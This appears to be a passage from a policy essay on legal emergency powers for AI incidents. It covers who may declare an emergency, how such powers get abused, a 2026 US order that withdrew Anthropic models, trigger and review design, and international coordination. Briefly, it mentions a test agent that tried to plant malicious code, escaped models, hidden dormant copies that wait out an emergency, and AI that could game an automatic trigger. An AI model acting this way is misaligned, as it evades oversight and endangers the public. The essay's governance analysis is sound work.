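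Even with better funding, a testing institute might see less of a company's work if it could shut the company down. Declaring emergencies would also be a large change of role for such institutes, which the international Seoul Statement of Intent describes as bodies for safety research, testing and guidance, according to LawAI, a legal research group. LawAI adds that the scope of Germany's planned institute is still unsettled. An institute can also cause the incident. Britain's AI Security Institute was running the test in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project.

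Elected leaders have the best claim to order measures that affect everyone. *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab, 2026) defends this role for American governors, calling them the primary crisis managers in the federal system. But a head of government would learn about an AI incident second-hand, and might have political reasons to declare an emergency or avoid declaring one.

Legislators should probably divide emergency powers among three parties. An AI institute could judge whether a system has escaped, a cyber agency could order the early, reversible measures, and the head of government could approve any measure that would cut off a region's power or networks. The three can argue while a threat grows, so legislators should specify what each may do without waiting for the others.

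### The case against easy emergency powers

Some critics think the greater danger is that officials will use emergency powers too readily. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, an October post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) warned that concern about catastrophic AI risks could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke these powers before any emergency occurs. In May, he had argued in *The End of the AI Binary* that only Congress should create mandatory vetting of AI models, and that its failure to act doesn't entitle the President to act alone.

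Public opinion makes this worry more plausible. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. If Congress won't enact a pause, a president or governor could be tempted to impose one by declaring an emergency.

The record of the National Emergencies Act supports Frazier. President Carter declared an emergency over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents kept renewing the emergency for more than four decades.

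The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both houses. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in an immigration case, that such votes had no legal force unless they went to the President for signature. Congress amended the Act in 1985, and the President can now veto a resolution that ends an emergency unless two-thirds of both houses vote to override him. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to build a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions. Congress did end the COVID-19 national emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

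Most of the long-running emergencies support economic sanctions on foreign governments and groups, so they affect daily life in the United States much less than you might expect from their number. But they show how a temporary finding can become a permanent legal basis for regulation, which is close to what Frazier fears for AI.

Duration is only part of the problem. The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that many US emergency powers have become "near-blank checks", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). Rosenzweig, in *State of Permanent Fake Emergency*, accuses Trump of inventing emergencies to take over policing in Washington, crack down on immigration and impose tariffs. The Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in February 2026, about a year after the first ones took effect. A firm shut down by an emergency order might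 not survive a year of litigation.

Officials who overuse emergency powers can also lose them. All fifty governors used sweeping emergency measures during COVID-19, and many state legislatures then took away some of their authority. Schwab calls this a "shortsighted" overcorrection. If he is right, officials who misuse an AI emergency power could leave their successors without one when an AI actually escapes.

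### Would it be safer not to define the power?

Frazier's critics can reply that officials will act in a crisis whether or not they have a suitable power, and that they are easier to restrain if the rules already exist. The order against Anthropic in June is a good test of this. It is the closest the US government has come to shutting down an AI system in a hurry, although it wasn't a formal emergency declaration and nobody had lost control of a model.

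Researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. This led to a ban on foreign access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 model. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the dispute over how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said it could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said the flaw had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

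The government let some vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, says the order angered Europeans and hurt cyber defenders, who used the models.

Frazier could cite this as proof that officials overreact, but they acted without a defined AI emergency power, using export controls that may not cover access to a model on American servers. Rozenshtein describes a "standardless export letter" and wants Congress to set standards and a process. Rasser argues that the current system is the one most open to capture, because a rival's private report led to a shutdown without public findings or independent checks. Officials shouldn't have to guess Amazon's motives for the report, which are unclear because it is both a rival of Anthropic and a major investor in it.

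The reply is persuasive up to a point, but the National Emergencies Act, which Congress passed to restrain presidents, still left them free to decide what counts as an emergency and to renew one on their own. Defining a power beforehand helps only if the definition excludes something, officials can't get around it by using another law, and someone else can end the emergency. Chachko and Linos defend using emergency powers for a wider range of crises in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, but within a framework they call restrictive. For AI, such a framework would at least require specific evidence of an escape, not just general fear of what AI might do.

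### Starting an emergency

Wilkinson and colleagues want emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions set in advance, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. An automatic trigger prevents officials from hesitating or protecting a favoured company, but hoaxers or an AI that has learned the rule could manipulate it.

A compromise would be to leave the decision to a person but set a deadline that starts automatically. If investigators found an unauthorised copy of a model on an outside server, for instance, the responsible official would have 12 hours to declare an emergency or give a legislative committee written reasons for not doing so. This would stop officials from putting off the decision, though they could still say no out of habit.

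Requiring a second person to agree would prevent some false alarms and cause some misses. Suppose each of two officials recognises 80 percent of real emergencies and wrongly sees an emergency in 5 percent of harmless incidents. If they judge independently, the results are:

| Rule | Real emergencies missed | Harmless incidents declared emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 20% | 5% |
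| Both must agree | 36% | 0.25% |
| Either may declare | 4% | 9.75% |

The two officials would probably rely on the same briefing, so a second opinion would change less than the table suggests. It makes sense to let either official declare an emergency for measures that are easy to reverse, and to require both for a regional shutdown. Giving more people access to a shutdown mechanism also gives an attacker more people to impersonate. A mechanism that could disable many important systems at once would be an obvious target, although the title of a Washington Examiner opinion article, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), overstates the danger.

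Officials can avoid much of the delay by acting first and having experts review the decision within days, as Tedros did over Ebola in May 2026. Rasser instead proposes an agency that would first spend up to 72 hours checking a claim, then issue a temporary order and publish a written determination within 30 days. If the agency missed a deadline, the order would lapse.

That would suit a flaw like the one in Fable 5, where the developer still controls the model. It would be too slow for an escape, because a threat that doubles daily grows eightfold in 72 hours. In that case, the order to isolate machines should come first, and the review should be finished within 72 hours. The 30-day deadline wouldn't have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted only 18 days. An independent check in the first three days might have shortened it, and so might Rasser's milder remedies, such as requiring a patch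 and closer monitoring.

Letting an official act before review invites carelessness, because the official may count on the reviewers to catch mistakes, and the reviewers may be reluctant to overrule a public decision. An order should therefore end unless the reviewers confirm it. If it continued until they objected, their easiest choice would be to do nothing and leave it in force.

### Ending an emergency and paying for mistakes

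An expiry date prevents emergencies from lasting indefinitely, but renewal can become routine. Experience with the National Emergencies Act suggests that who can renew an emergency matters more than how often. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters limited a governor's emergency declaration to 21 days unless the legislature extends it. By contrast, the President can keep renewing a national emergency if Congress does nothing.

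A short time limit on an emergency carries a particular risk with AI, since a hidden copy of the system could stay inactive until the emergency ended. Officials should be able to declare a new emergency quickly if they find fresh evidence, but not to extend the old one just because they can't prove that every copy is gone, which may never be possible.

Compensation would make it easier for innocent companies to cooperate. Rasser describes Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued over the June order and told the court that losing access threatened its survival. A data centre that expects to bear such losses has good reason to fight an order or keep quiet about strange accounts. In bird flu outbreaks, the US Department of Agriculture gives farmers a reason to report early by paying them for live poultry it orders destroyed, but not for birds already killed by the disease.

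Compensation could make developers careless. To discourage this, the government could pay customers and data centres in full but refuse to pay a developer whose poor security had allowed the escape. The money should come from a separate fund, because an agency that had to cover a $2 billion mistake itself would demand far too much evidence before acting. The fund should publish its accounts so that taxpayers can see what false alarms cost.

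### People who raise the alarm

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine a company whose employees are worried about a dangerous model but don't know whom in government to tell, or whether anyone would take them seriously. They propose a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, and inspectors based inside AI companies. People also need to know that an honest mistake won't end their careers. The dismissal of the CDC's director after the 1976 swine flu campaign sets a discouraging example for officials.

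American aviation has a workable model for protecting people who report safety problems. Pilots can report them to NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. Similar protection for AI workers would lead some to report problems they would otherwise keep quiet about, but it would also bring in more weak reports and some malicious ones. It should cover anyone who reasonably believes a report to be true, and exclude a person or company that invents evidence against a rival. Screening weak reports takes time, but this is a minor drawback if a report leads only to an investigation.

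Drills would show whether these arrangements work. Wasil and colleagues recommend holding them regularly, and Wilkinson and colleagues would also use them to practise explaining a crisis to the public. A drill might reveal, for example, that the official who must approve an order can't be reached on a weekend, or that a cloud company doesn't know which machines the order covers.

Drills can also cause false alarms. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent the whole state a warning of an incoming missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, partly because nobody had prepared one. AI drills should therefore include cancelling a declaration. They should also include false alarms, because people who practise only for real emergencies may learn to approve every order.

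### Could there be a WHO for AI?

A rogue AI could cross borders within minutes, so there is a good case for an international body that could declare an emergency. However, much of the early evidence of an escape would be in the records of a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, whereas doctors in any country can detect an outbreak. Wilkinson and colleagues think neither government will agree to enforceable international rules at present. They argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty, and that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

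A body that only declared emergencies might not need that access. It could begin with reports from victims, since Hugging Face noticed its intruders before OpenAI knew about them. If investigators recovered a copy of a model, they could ask developers to compare it with fingerprints of their own models, without anyone handing over the weights. A simple fingerprint identifies only an exact copy, so a model that had altered itself would require more complicated tests. A developer could also lie about the result. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that independent auditors can check limits on AI development. However, confirming an escape overnight is harder than checking routine compliance.

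China and the United States may differ less in their approaches to emergencies than in their politics. China is extending its general emergency framework to advanced AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that the framework's prevention and warning stages fit well with the safety policies of leading AI developers, who test models for dangerous capabilities and plan safeguards in advance. Chinese and American officials could therefore adopt similar warning signs without first signing a treaty.

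Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress on global rules only after a crisis makes inaction too harmful. Their best example is probably the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, after which governments took five months to adopt a convention requiring states to give early notice of nuclear accidents that affect other countries. The 2008 financial crisis also produced lasting institutions. Wilkinson and colleagues say this was partly because all the major economies were suffering, and because finance ministries and central banks already existed.

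But a crisis may not be enough. COVID-19 killed millions of people and led to much weaker cooperation, because governments disagreed about its origins and the WHO couldn't enforce anything. A rogue AI from an American company that mainly damaged China could easily lead to a similar dispute. The incidents of 2026 have so far produced national plans, bills and voluntary commitments, but no international body to declare an emergency. This fits the paper's argument, although its three main case studies can't show that a crisis is necessary. A near miss is sometimes enough. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis ended without a war.

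Governments can prepare for either possibility. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest drafting agreements in advance, so that states could adopt them quickly, and setting up emergency channels between governments. They would begin with rapid-response teams from allied countries' AI institutes, and consider a formal international organisation only in the longer term. The allied teams would be easier to create, but they would leave out China, so a direct line to Beijing would be at least as important.

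A small body with a modest version of the WHO's role also seems possible. It would receive notices, compare evidence and publish a finding, but it could not order a shutdown. National authorities would still have to act before it reached a finding, because rival governments are unlikely to agree in the few days when containment is easiest.
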